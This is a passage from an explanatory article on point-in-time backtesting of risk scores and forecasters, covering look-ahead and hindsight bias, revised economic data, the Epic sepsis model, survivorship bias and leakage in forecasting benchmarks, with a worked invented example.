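# Point-in-time backtesting of scores: look-ahead bias, same-team scoring and how to guard against them

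## What a point-in-time backtest is and where later information gets in

A point-in-time backtest evaluates a score or forecasting method on past cases as if it were being run on an earlier date. The people running it already know how the cases turned out, so they get results immediately, but they have to keep everything learned since that date out of the test.

A score is a number given to a case by a fixed rule to predict an outcome, such as whether a patient will have a stroke or a borrower will default. The rubric is the written rule, which sets out the items, the scale for each item and the weights. In a backtest, testers apply the rubric to old cases and compare the scores with what happened. They backdate the scores to a set day, called the as-of date, and may use nothing that became available after it.

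### Why people test on the past

Doctors use scores such as SCORE2 and QRISK3 to estimate a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years (van Dalen 2026, *Risk prediction for individual patients*). A live test of such a score means scoring patients today and counting heart attacks until 2036, but a researcher with good records from 2016 can run the same test now. Forecasts of news events take less time to test, but the wait is still months or years, which is too slow for anyone who wants to compare each new model as it comes out (Paleka, Goel and colleagues 2025, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*). Live tests also make it hard to compare forecasters tested in different periods, because they answer different questions. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng 2026) makes this point in favour of backtests.

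In a live test, the outcome cannot leak into the scores because it does not exist yet. A backtest lacks that guarantee. The outcome is already in databases, newspapers and people's memories, so the testers have to show that none of it reached the scores. Fonseca (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, describes a backtest as "a claim about a decision that was never made". Nobody scored those patients in 2016, so the result is useful only if the scores are the ones somebody would have given then.

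### An invented example

Suppose a public agency wants a risk score for its large software projects (the example and all its numbers are invented). In 2026 its analysts write a rubric with five items: how far a project is over budget, how far it is behind schedule, how many senior staff have left, how heavily it depends on one supplier, and how untried its technology is. Each item gets 0, 1 or 2 points, so the total runs from 0 to 10, and a higher total means a higher risk of failure.

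The analysts test the score on 40 projects that were under way at the end of 2018, of which 20 later failed and 20 survived. In 2026, nearly eight years later, a scorer reads a case packet of dated documents for each project and fills in the rubric as of 31 December 2018.

### The rule

A score given as of date t may depend only on what was available by t. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), a paper on predicting students' results from the logs of course software, states this formally. Let R(≤t) be the set of records about a case dated no later than t. The inputs to the prediction must equal φ(R(≤t)), where φ is a fixed procedure for turning records into inputs. Records dated after t have to be removed before any averaging or merging, because removing them afterwards leaves their effect on the average. If the agency's analysts grade each overrun against the average overrun of all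 projects from 2010 to 2025, seven years of later information enter every score, even though each packet contains only old documents.

A piece of data is available from the time someone could first read it, which often differs from the time it describes. Fonseca separates these two times. Wang and colleagues give the example of a question posed on 1 July 2026 about British economic growth in the second quarter. The quarter had ended, but the statistics office did not publish its first estimate until 13 August, so a forecaster could not use it on 1 July. Data about the future can be available too, so a supplier's notice from November 2018 that it would close in 2020 belongs in the packet. The packet should exclude a project's 2018 accounts if the agency did not issue them until April 2019.

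Fonseca illustrates the rule with an idea from computer security. If two worlds are identical up to the end of 2018, and a project then fails in one and survives in the other, a fair procedure gives the project the same score in both. If the scores differ, the procedure has used information from after 2018.

For software, part of this can be checked mechanically. Fonseca proves that no program can certify every possible data pipeline as free of later information, because a pipeline can make the release time of one item depend on the values of others. But most real pipelines set release times by a schedule, and for those there is a fast checker that never passes a leaky pipeline, though it sometimes rejects a clean one. In a trial with 33 planted leaks, the checker missed none, while a commonly used type of detector, which runs a pipeline twice and compares the outputs, missed 18. If that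 type of detector finds no leak, that is only weak evidence that there is none. Inspecting code also can't show what a human scorer remembers or what a language model learned from its training text.

### Four routes for later information

In the 40-project example, knowledge from after 2018 can reach the result by four routes.

- The inputs: the budget figure in a packet comes from accounts that the agency corrected in 2020.
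- The choice of cases: the analysts find their projects by searching today's news archive, which is full of spectacular failures and has little on projects that somebody quietly shut down.
- The design of the rubric: the analysts include the item on suppliers because they remember that several of the 20 failures began with a supplier's bankruptcy in 2021.
- The scorer's own knowledge: a scorer recognises a project from the newspapers and gives 2 points for staff departures where the documents support only 1.

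Removing late documents from the packets corrects only the inputs. For a whole backtest, the list of cases and the rubric must also be ones that somebody could have drawn up at the as-of date, or at least without using the outcomes.

Researchers have known about some of these routes for a long time. In *Sample-Dependent Results Using Accounting and Market Data*, Banz and Breen (1986) suspected that both the figures and the selection of firms in COMPUSTAT, a standard database of company accounts, were biased. They compared it with a database free of both problems and found that portfolios chosen from the two sources earned significantly different returns. The difference changed the conclusion of a hypothesis test.

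*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for judging studies of prediction models in medicine. Reviewers use it to check whether the predictors were available when doctors would use the model, whether the inclusion and exclusion of patients left a representative set, and whether the people who assessed the predictors knew the outcomes. These questions correspond to the inputs, the cases and the scorer in a backtest. The checklist applies less well to the rubric. Its nearest question is about leakage between the data used to build a model and the data used to test it, but the agency's analysts could bring later knowledge into their rubric from memory.

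### Look-ahead bias and hindsight bias

Look-ahead bias is the error in a backtest that comes from using information that did not exist, or that nobody could get, on the as-of date. It can occur without any human judgement, for example when a spreadsheet formula reads the corrected budget figure instead of the original. In *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026) reviewed 164 conference papers on language models in finance and found that 26.8% acknowledged look-ahead bias. Some of the papers that did not mention it may still have avoided it.

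Hindsight bias is people's tendency, measured in psychology experiments, to see an outcome as more predictable once they know it. It can occur without a backtest. For example, a manager who reads an old project file after the project has collapsed and thinks that anyone could have seen it coming may well be showing hindsight bias.

Hindsight bias in the scorer can introduce look-ahead bias into a backtest even when the inputs are clean. A scorer may receive a packet with nothing in it later than December 2018 but know that the project failed. If that knowledge leads the scorer to read an ambiguous memo about staffing more negatively, the score depends on the outcome, and better archives will not fix the problem.

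"Point-in-time" also has an unrelated meaning in banking, which can mislead anyone searching the literature. The Saudi Central Bank (SAMA) describes point-in-time ratings in its rulebook as reflecting a borrower's present condition and so changing with the business cycle. "Through-the-cycle" ratings, the alternative, are much less sensitive to booms and recessions. With either kind, a bank may have calculated its old ratings from data that it didn't have at the time.

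### Two measures of accuracy

Most of the evidence on later information is a change in either the AUC or the Brier score. Six of the invented projects are enough to show how both work. The analysts in this example divide each score by ten to get a probability of failure.

| Project | Outcome | Score | Forecast probability of failure | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | failed | 8 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
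| B | failed | 6 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| C | failed | 4 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| D | survived | 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| E | survived | 4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| F | survived | 2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The AUC (area under the curve, named after a graph that also gives its value) is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Medical papers often call it the c-statistic. *Perioperative risk scores*, an article on predicting the risks of surgery, notes that the two are the same for yes-or-no outcomes and that 0.5 is no better than guessing. To calculate the AUC here, we pair each failed project with each survivor, which gives nine pairs. A and B each score higher than all three survivors. C scores lower than D, the same as E and higher than F. Counting the tie as half a win gives 7.5 wins out of 9, an AUC of 0.83.

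The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with failure coded as 1 and survival as 0. The squared errors in the table add up to 1.01, and dividing by six gives a score of 0.168. Lower is better, and a useful benchmark is 0.25, the score for forecasting 0.5 every time. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that the chance of failure is q but reports p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q.

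The AUC and the Brier score can disagree because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose half of a set of projects fail, and a forecaster gives every failure a 0.3 probability of failing and every survivor 0.2. The AUC is a perfect 1, but the Brier score is 0.265, which is worse than the 0.25 from giving every project 0.5.

If the scorer remembers that C later failed and gives it one extra point on each of two items, its score rises from 4 to 6. C now scores higher than all three survivors, the AUC rises from 0.83 to 1, and the Brier score improves from 0.168 to 0.135. The jump is large because there are only six cases. With all 40 projects there are 400 pairs, so moving one failed project from below every survivor to above them all adds 20 correctly ranked pairs, or 0.05 to the AUC. Remembering a handful of failures could still make a mediocre score look impressive.

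### How large the effect can be

Real leaks can be at least as large. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) stored what commercial search services returned for prediction-market questions while those questions were still open. Once the outcomes were known, they reran the searches for 60 of the questions, with filters meant to admit only pages published before the original date. A language model forecasting from the stored results had a Brier score of 0.224, not much better than answering 0.5 every time. The same model, given the filtered later results instead, scored 0.137 with one service and 0.080 with another. When a language model checked the results behind the 0.080 score, it found material that all but stated the outcome for 92% of the questions. It also flagged 10% of the questions in the stored results, partly through false alarms.

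In *FinForesight*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared backtests with live forecasts. They gave three models three kinds of financial question about the American market, some already settled and some still open, over matched one-week windows. With ordinary web search, backtest and live scores differed by 0.120 on average, a large gap given that overall scores in their main test ranged from 0.56 to 0.71. Blocking pages with later dates cut the difference to 0.062, and adding a filter in which a language model checked each page for signs of later information cut it to 0.029. Some of the original difference might have arisen because one week was easier to forecast than another, but that would not explain why it shrank as the search controls tightened. Liu and colleagues still regard a controlled backtest as a practical stand-in for live testing, not a replacement.

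## Reconstructing what was known on a past date

A backtest has to go by the day each fact became available, but many databases store only the period the fact describes. In a spreadsheet of agency spending, a row marked "2018" shows the year the agency spent the money, but not when the accounts came out or whether anyone has changed the number since.

### Late, revised and restated figures

Heij, van Dijk and Groenen (2009), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Real-Time Data*, list the publication delays for 14 monthly series on the American economy. Going by their list, a forecaster in late December has building permits up to November, new factory orders up to October, and manufacturing and trade sales only up to September. A test that uses December's figures for all three at that date relies on data that had not yet been published.

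Testers can also leave out data that was known on the past date. McGuckin (2003) notes that the old procedure for calculating the US leading index, a monthly index of where the economy is heading, ignored recent figures that were already available.

Published figures also change. Croushore and Stark (2000), in *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Data Bank*, trace 23 years of revisions to the growth of American output in the first quarter of 1977. The government first put it at an annual rate of 5.2%. Three months later the figure was 7.5%, and by late 1980 it was 9.6%. A revision in late 1985 lowered it to 5.6%, and in 2000 it was 5.0%. Anyone studying that quarter in 1981 would have used a figure nearly twice as high as the one available in 2000.

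Some of these revisions replaced rough estimates with better ones once tax records and censuses became available. Others changed what the statistic measures. In October 1999, for example, government statisticians began to count software bought by businesses as investment instead of an office expense. Averaging over several years reduces the effect of revisions but doesn't remove it. In *A real-time data set for macroeconomists* (2001), Croushore and Stark report that American business investment grew by 5.7% a year from late 1989 to late 1994 in the data available in 1995, but by 2.7% a year over the same period in the data available in 1999.

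Companies also revise their figures, and a restatement can be part of the outcome that a score is meant to predict. Enron, an American energy company, reported a profit of $979 million for 2000. In November 2001 it cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by almost $600 million, and it filed for bankruptcy less than a month later. A backtest of a bankruptcy score as of June 2001 has to use the original profits, even though they were false, because no others were available then. A backtest that used the restated profits would credit the score with detecting a problem that Enron revealed only as it collapsed.

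### Finding the figures as they stood

The best remedy is an archive that keeps every version. Croushore and Stark call the data available on a particular date a vintage. At the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, they built a database with a vintage for the middle of every quarter from November 1965 onwards. Most of the work was typing in numbers from old government publications, but dating the numbers was harder because the publications did not always give the day a revision came out. When they were unsure of a date, they left the figure out until they were sure when the public could have seen it. They also checked that components added up to their totals and plotted the series to catch typing errors.

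The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis has kept a similar archive, ALFRED, since 2006. It holds old versions of the series in FRED, the bank's public database of economic statistics. In an example from the St. Louis Fed's *ALFRED* help page, the government reported an unemployment rate of 5.3% for January 1990 on 2 February 1990 and revised it to 5.4% on 8 March 1996. The St. Louis Fed's *FRED versus ALFRED* explains that both services use the same web addresses and return the current version of the data by default. A program that requests the January 1990 rate without setting a past viewing date therefore gets the revised number.

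EDGAR, the US securities regulator's filing system, keeps a company's original annual report and any later amendment as separate documents and records when it accepted each one. A commercial table of company earnings may hold only the latest version, so the filings are the safer source. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine stores dated copies of web pages. A copy from October 2018 is good evidence that the text was public by then, though images and embedded tables on the same page can come from copies made on other days.

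If no archive exists, the analysts can use a lag rule. A score as of date t may use a figure for a period ending on date e only if e + L ≤ t, where L is the longest known publication delay for figures of that kind. If the agency has sometimes taken six months to publish its annual accounts, a score as of 31 December 2018 may use the accounts for 2017 but not those for 2018. L has to come from the years under test. Until November 2000, most of the series that Heij and colleagues list came out after two months, not one, so applying today's delays to a 1995 forecast would include a month of data that had not yet been published.

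A lag rule corrects only for publication delay. The October figure it allows may include revisions that statisticians made five years later, so the rule works best for figures that nobody revises, such as market interest rates.

### The dispute over the leading index

Economists have argued for decades about how much revised data exaggerated the accuracy of one well-known score, the US index of leading indicators. The index combines series that tend to turn before the economy does, including building permits, stock prices and new claims for unemployment insurance. In *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, Diebold and Rudebusch (1991) tested it on the "provisional and partially revised data" that forecasters had at the time, rather than the revised data used in earlier tests, and found a "substantial deterioration" in its forecasts. According to Heij and colleagues' summary,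 the index improved forecasts of industrial production a good deal when the data were revised, but with the data of the time the benefit disappeared, and a simple model using only past production often did best.

McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2003), in *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index*, disagreed. Both worked at The Conference Board, the business research group that now publishes the index, so they had a stake in the answer. They collected 407 monthly vintages, from December 1968 to October 2002. For each vintage, they fitted an equation to the data from January 1959 onwards and forecast growth in the coincident index, which combines employment, income, sales and industrial production to measure the current state of the economy.

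The benchmark equation forecasts this growth from its own past values alone. McGuckin and Ozyildirim then added past growth in the leading index, first using the later revised figures and then the figures published at the time. They did this for 36 models, which differ in how far ahead they forecast, the span over which they measure growth and how many past values they use. The table gives the mean squared error averaged over the 36 models and multiplied by 100,000, with the change from the benchmark in brackets.

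| Forecast period | Benchmark | With revised index | With index as published at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–2002 | 8.034 | 5.308 (−34%) | 7.386 (−8%) |
| 1968–1988 | 10.935 | 6.884 (−37%) | 10.106 (−8%) |
| 1989–2002 | 3.723 | 2.968 (−20%) | 3.342 (−10%) |

Over the whole period, the revised index lowered the error by 2.726, compared with 0.648 for the index as originally published. So about three-quarters of the improvement in the revised-data test was never available to a forecaster. The published index still reduced the error fairly consistently, in 33 of the 36 models.

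Both sides therefore agree that revised data make the index look better than it was, but they disagree about whether it is still useful without the revisions. McGuckin and Ozyildirim reproduced the negative result with Diebold and Rudebusch's kind of model, so they attributed the disagreement to the models. Diebold and Rudebusch had forecast monthly levels and changes, while McGuckin and Ozyildirim forecast growth over one to nine months and preferred the broader coincident index as the target. McGuckin and Ozyildirim also rejected Diebold and Rudebusch's suspicion that the index's makers had chosen its components to fit history.

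Neither test was fully point-in-time, because both took past values of the target from revised data that forecasters did not have at the time. McGuckin and Ozyildirim acknowledge this and argue that it favors the benchmark, making it harder for the index to show any value. *Real-time macroeconomic forecasting with leading indicators* (2011), the journal version of Heij and colleagues' study, supports their argument for industrial production, where mixing real-time and revised data hid some of the index's predictive value.

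Heij and colleagues' second objection is to a 2007 paper by McGuckin, Ozyildirim and Zarnowitz, but it also applies to the 2003 one. In 24 of the 36 models, the period over which growth is measured is longer than the forecast horizon. For example, a model might use data up to August to forecast growth over the nine months to September. Eight of those months are already over, so this is hardly a forecast of the next nine months. But the benchmark has the same advantage, and the overlap does not obviously favour the index.

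Heij and colleagues ran their own test on vintages from 1989 to 2009, taking every input from the data available at the time, and got the reverse of both earlier results. The index lowered the forecast error for industrial production by 8%, 14% and 15% at horizons of one, three and six months. It did not improve forecasts of the coincident index at one month and made them slightly worse at three and six. The researchers suggest that industrial production became easier to forecast partly because its revisions shrank after 1989. The coincident index is still revised a lot, with a correlation of only 0.55 between the first and final figures for its monthly growth, against 0.85 for industrial production.

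Even that result depends on the years chosen. The index did badly at forecasting the coincident index from 1989 to 1993, but at three and six months ahead it lowered the error in each of the next three five-year periods. The real-time value of the index is probably small and varies with the target, the model and the period. There is much less doubt that the 34% improvement is an example of look-ahead bias, since anyone who had tested the index on a single file of revised data would have reported it as forecasting skill.

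### The Taylor rule with the data of the time

Revised data can also make a past decision look wrong when it followed a rule exactly. The economist John Taylor proposed a formula in 1993 for the federal funds rate, the short-term interest rate that the US central bank steers:

rate = 1 + 1.5 × inflation + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which the economy's output is above or below the level it can sustain. Suppose inflation is 3% and the central bank's staff estimate a gap of −2%. The formula gives 1 + 4.5 − 1 = 4.5%. A few years later, better data put the gap for that quarter at zero, and the formula gives 5.5%. A central bank that set the rate at 4.5% followed the rule, but a researcher using the revised data would conclude that it kept the rate one percentage point too low.

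Orphanides (1997), in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, measured this effect for 1987 to 1992. He compared Federal Reserve staff's estimates for each quarter, taken from forecasts prepared for the rate-setting committee, with data from late 1994. The revisions raised the average output gap from −1.25% to −0.23% and average inflation from 3.46% to 3.76%. The formula gives a rate of about 5.57% with the original averages and about 6.53% with the revised ones, which matches the average difference of 0.96 percentage points that Orphanides reports. The change in the output gap accounts for 0.51 points of that difference and the change in inflation for 0.45. In one quarter the difference reached 1.99 points.

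The rule had become popular largely because it seemed to describe what the Federal Reserve had done. Orphanides found that the difference between the actual rate and the rule had a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points with revised data and 0.68 with the data available at the time. The quarterly change in the actual rate had a standard deviation of only 0.54, so somebody who expected the rate to stay the same would have predicted it more accurately than somebody applying the rule with the staff's forecasts.

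The revised data also led some observers to think the Federal Reserve had held the rate below the rule in 1992 to help an economy with financial troubles. With the data available at the time, the actual rate was above the rule throughout that year. The recovery looked weaker then than it did later, and the official announcement that the recession had ended in March 1991 came only in December 1992.

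Revised data can also make the fit worse. Gavin and Mandal (2001), in *Economic News and Monetary Policy*, compared the rule with the actual rate from 1983 to 2000 and found that it fitted better with the data available at the time. They show this in a chart and give no measure of the fit, so their evidence is weaker than Orphanides's, but it covers a much longer period. A tester who has only revised data therefore can't assume the direction of the error.

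### When the as-of date itself comes too late

A test can be unfair even when every item in a hospital record has the right timestamp, as with the Epic sepsis model. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, sells a model that repeatedly scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. The model is useful if it warns doctors before they suspect sepsis themselves.

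In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested the first version on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
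|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign that doctors were acting | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Removing scores given after the outcome had occurred lowers the figure from 0.87 to 0.62. Also removing scores given after a doctor had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test lowers it to 0.47, which is no better than guessing. These orders suggest that the doctor already suspected sepsis, and in 85% of the stays with sepsis, one of them came before the patient met the criteria. The first version of the model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis, even though the score was meant to alert doctors to it.

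Moving the cut-off earlier also leaves the model with fewer measurements, so part of the fall may come from a harder task. The AUC also depended on which type of order set the cut-off. It was 0.53 when Kamran and colleagues counted only scores from before the blood culture, and 0.61 when they counted those from before the fluids.

Other outside tests of the first version were also disappointing. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a pooled AUC of 0.65, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own studies. In two county emergency departments in 2023, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found that the median warning came zero minutes before sepsis.

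The second version does much better with an early cut-off. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and from 0.80 to 0.90 before doctors acted. An early cut-off therefore doesn't ruin every model's results, so it can be used to find the models that depend on doctors' actions.

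The as-of date should depend on the decision the score is meant to inform. If the agency's board decides each October which software projects to keep, a score dated 31 December comes too late. By then the packet may contain the board's decision to cut a project's budget, and a score that merely reflected that decision would be counted as a correct prediction.

### Building the case packet

The person who gathers the documents should not also score them. Gatherers have to look through archives that run past the as-of date, so they are likely to learn how some projects ended. Before opening any archive, they should write one list of the documents to look for (progress reports, budgets, minutes, staffing lists) and use it for every project. Otherwise, a gatherer who knows that a project failed may search longer for warning signs.

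They also have to decide who counts as a reader. An internal memo from November 2018 was available to the agency's managers but not to a journalist. The packet should include it if the score is for managers, but not if the score is for outsiders.

The log needs a line for every document found, including those left out, with the period it describes, the day it became available and the evidence for that day. For one of the invented projects, with an as-of date of 31 December 2018, it might look like this:

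| Document | Period described | Available from | Evidence for that date | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress report | July–September 2018 | 9 November 2018 | Email that circulated it | Include |
| Annual accounts | 2018 | April 2019 | Publication notice | Exclude |
| Budget, corrected in 2020 | 2018 | 2020 | Note on the correction | Exclude; find the original |
| Undated staffing memo | Unclear | 3 December 2018 at the latest | Attached to minutes of that day | Include |
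| Supplier's web page, edited in 2021 | Current services | 2 October 2018 | Archived copy from that day | Include the archived copy only |
| Undated risk note | Unclear | Unknown | None | Exclude |

The gatherer should also log where and when they found each document and keep a copy, so that a second person can check a sample of the dates.

An undated document can be included if other evidence shows that it existed by the as-of date, such as an email it was attached to or a dated reply that quotes it. The date in a file listing is weak evidence, because copying or opening a file can change it. Without better evidence, the document is left out, as Croushore and Stark's doubtful figures were.

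If someone edited a document after the as-of date, the packet should contain the last version from on or before that date. The date at the top of a web page is often the day the page first appeared, and the text may be years newer. A search engine's date filter can't replace an archived copy. If no suitable version survives, the gatherer should leave out the whole document, because removing only the later passages would mean guessing which ones they are.

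Strict exclusion may leave the scorer with less information than a real scorer would have had in 2018. It can also affect failed and surviving projects differently. A failed project may lead to an inquiry, and inquiries collect and date documents that would otherwise have been lost. The failures would then have thicker packets, and a scorer could learn to recognize them by packet size. After the scoring, someone should count the included and excluded documents separately for failures and survivors. If the counts differ much, the analysts can have the projects rescored using only the types of document available for nearly all of them, and check whether the AUC drops.

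## Choosing cases and questions without using their outcomes

Even if every document in the agency's 40 packets has the right date, the backtest could still be unfair, because the analysts picked the 40 projects in 2026. How easily they can find a project today may depend on how it ended.

### Cases that dropped out of the records

Survivorship bias is the error that comes from studying only the cases that lasted long enough to appear in today's records. Economists have measured it in investment funds, where companies close poor performers or merge them into other funds, and many commercial databases list only the funds still running. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) instead uses returns for all known diversified American share funds from 1962 to 1995. Of the 2,071 funds, 725 had disappeared by the end of 1995, and these had underperformed the survivors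 by about 4% a year.

Leaving out the vanished funds raised the average annual return by only 0.07 percentage points in one-year samples, but by about 1 point in samples longer than 15 years. The bias grows with sample length because funds tend to close after several bad years rather than one. Suppose a fund closes when its total return over three years falls below some threshold. A return from the last year of the sample has counted towards only one such test, but a return from five years earlier has counted towards three, so the survivors' returns from the earlier year are more heavily selected. Longer samples have a larger share of such years. If a single bad year were enough to close a fund, the bias would be the same at any length.

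Survivorship bias can make a forecasting method look worse as well as better. Carhart and colleagues found that it weakened the evidence that funds' good or bad performance persists. A fund that did badly in one period remains in the sample only if it did well enough in the next, so bad performance looks more temporary than it was.

Survivorship bias can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. Dimensional's *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?* covers 4,102 US stock funds from 1991 to 2020. Of the funds still open at the end, 4.5% had reliably earned more than their exposure to known risks would explain. Of all the funds, only 2.4% had, below the 3.2% that luck alone would produce. Anyone looking only at the survivors would have seen signs of skill that the full list does not support.

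A list drawn up today can also favour winners. If researchers test a trading strategy on the current members of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, some of those companies will be on the list because their shares rose during the test period. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, noted that many tests of trading by language models used a handful of well-known shares such as Tesla and Amazon. When they tested over 100 shares across two decades, the reported advantages shrank markedly. The choice of shares can't explain all of that, because one system, FinMem, also did worse when they reran it on Tesla over the original six months. It returned 20% or 5%, depending on the language model, compared with the 62% originally reported.

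### Samples built from famous failures

Studying only disasters can show what they have in common, but not whether the same features were just as common in cases where no disaster happened.

On 27 January 1986, the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, managers discussed whether cold weather could damage the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that they had compared temperatures only for earlier flights with O-ring damage. Those temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. When the Commission added the flights without damage, it found that damage had occurred on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. The colder group was small, and the Commission made this comparison after the accident, when it had reason to suspect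 the cold, but the records of all 24 flights existed before the launch.

Economists can make the same mistake with credit booms, periods of unusually fast growth in bank lending. Booms preceded banking crises in Chile in 1982, Mexico in 1994 and several Asian countries in 1997, so a sample of well-known crises makes a boom look like a near-certain warning. Dell'Ariccia, Igan and colleagues applied one definition of a boom to 170 countries in *Policies for Macrofinancial Stability* (2012) and found 175 booms. Only about one in three led to a banking crisis within three years of its end. About two in three were followed by either a crisis or a period of below-trend growth, so the failure rate also depends on which outcomes are counted.

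Dell'Ariccia and colleagues identify credit booms by comparing each year's ratio of credit to national output with a trend fitted to that year and the ten before it. Other researchers fit the trend to the whole series, including the years after the boom. If lending collapses in those years, the trend is lower and the boom stands out more. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues report that fitting the trend this way slightly overestimates how often booms end badly.

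### Questions with only one possible answer

Tests of forecasters usually include only questions that events have already settled, which can give away the answer. Paleka and colleagues call this problem logical leakage. They give the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so in a test run in 2025, the question could count as settled only if she had already died. A forecaster who knew the date of the test could answer "no" without knowing anything about her health.

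Many questions with a deadline are lopsided in this way, because one answer can arrive at any time and the other only at the deadline. Suppose somebody asked in 2018 whether the agency would cancel each of 100 projects before 2031. By 2026 it has cancelled 30, and the other 70 are still running. If the testers keep only the settled questions, all 30 answers are "yes", and a forecaster who always says 0.9 gets an excellent Brier score of 0.01. A forecaster could do this without knowing about the test, just by generally expecting cancellations.

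Paleka and colleagues looked for such questions in published datasets. In one from Danny Halawi and colleagues, which contains questions settled between June 2023 and January 2024, at least 3.8% had been settled early and needed no forecasting. The dataset's selection rule also allowed questions like whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In PROPHET, a benchmark from 2025, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for anyone who knew they had been settled by August 2024.

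Shares of this size probably affect the average only modestly. If the shortcut lowers a forecaster's Brier score on the affected questions from 0.2 to a perfect 0, the overall score improves by about 0.008 when 3.8% of questions are affected and by 0.02 when 10% are. By comparison, the leaky searches in *ForecastGym* improved one model's score by as much as 0.144. However, both audit figures are minimums, and Paleka and colleagues do not show that any model used the shortcut.

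### Questions written from later news

Researchers who need thousands of questions sometimes have a language model write them from news articles published after the as-of date. The questions are supposed to be ones that somebody could have asked before that date. But the articles favour events that happened, because journalists write about schools that close, for example, and rarely about schools that stay open.

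They also lead to oddly specific questions. In a dataset by Hui Dai and colleagues, one question is whether somebody will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are ones nobody would have asked before the event, though they call that judgement subjective.

To measure how well answers can be predicted from a question's wording, the researchers trained DeBERTa, a small language model released in 2021, on earlier questions and tested it on later ones without giving it any news. Its accuracy passed 80% on yes-or-no questions from the Dai dataset, where guessing gives 50%, and reached up to 80% on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%. When they rebuilt the four-option questions with a newer model and better instructions, accuracy fell to 55%, still more than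 twice what guessing gives. On questions from Metaculus and Manifold, two forecasting sites where people write the questions, accuracy was only 55% and 59%.

DeBERTa had learned from thousands of questions with their answers, so a forecaster new to the dataset might not find the same shortcuts. Its score might even understate its skill, because a sensible forecaster gives very specific events a low probability, and many such events in this dataset happened.

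Back-generated questions can also leave out failures. Suppose a company closes in early 2025. In 2024 it would have been reasonable to ask about its revenue for the third quarter of 2025, and the correct answer is zero. But few journalists write about a company after it has closed, so a model that generates questions from news articles is unlikely to produce this one. Kong and colleagues count this as a form of survivorship bias.

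Some researchers add altered copies of the questions that have the opposite answer. This makes "yes" a less reliable guess, but the questions are still too specific. Two of Paleka's co-authors later focused on wording in a larger dataset, described in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025). The team told a language model not to reveal the answers in the questions it wrote, but over 40% of the ones a second model selected contained the answer word for word. Rewriting and rejecting questions dealt with about 90% of these, and a text search caught the rest. None of this changes which events the questions are about, and Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that relying on news still biases the set.

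### Listing every eligible case

The safest approach is to draw cases from a list (a "sampling frame") that somebody made at the time. In *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996) tracked every fund that existed at the end of 1976. When a fund merged with another, they used the merger terms to calculate its return. The agency could do the same with a project register from December 2018, following each project through any merger or change of name.

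The rules for including a project may use only facts available on the as-of date. For a date in December 2018, a rule can require a minimum budget at that time, but not three years of later progress reports, because that would remove the projects that collapsed first. An old list can also have gaps. Carhart and colleagues could find no return data for 53 of their vanished funds, often because the funds had been too small to appear in any published source.

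Paleka and colleagues recommend including a question only if testers could by now verify any of its possible answers. In 2026, this rules out asking whether a project will be cancelled before 2031 but allows asking whether it was cancelled before 2026. The agency's analysts should set one deadline for all projects before looking up any outcomes. The rule leaves a smaller set of questions, with fewer about the distant future.

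Questions that people asked at the time avoid the problems of back-generation, but they reflect the interests of whoever asked them. Many on the betting site Polymarket are about cryptocurrency and sport, and some on Manifold are about whether a user will go to the gym. If testers have to write questions afterwards, they can apply one template to every case on an old list, such as whether each company listed in 2024 will increase its revenue in a given quarter. The list will include companies that have since closed. ForecastBench, which takes many of its questions from templates, showed fewer obvious leaks, although many of those questions are only about whether some number will rise.

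### When failures are over-represented

Scoring a packet takes time, so the analysts may want to include every failure but only some of the survivors. This has little effect on the AUC if they choose the survivors at random, but it distorts any probabilities they calculate.

Suppose the 2018 register lists 200 projects, of which 20 failed and 180 survived. The analysts score all 20 failures and 20 randomly chosen survivors. For the table, we assume that the sampled survivors have the same mix of scores as the full 180.

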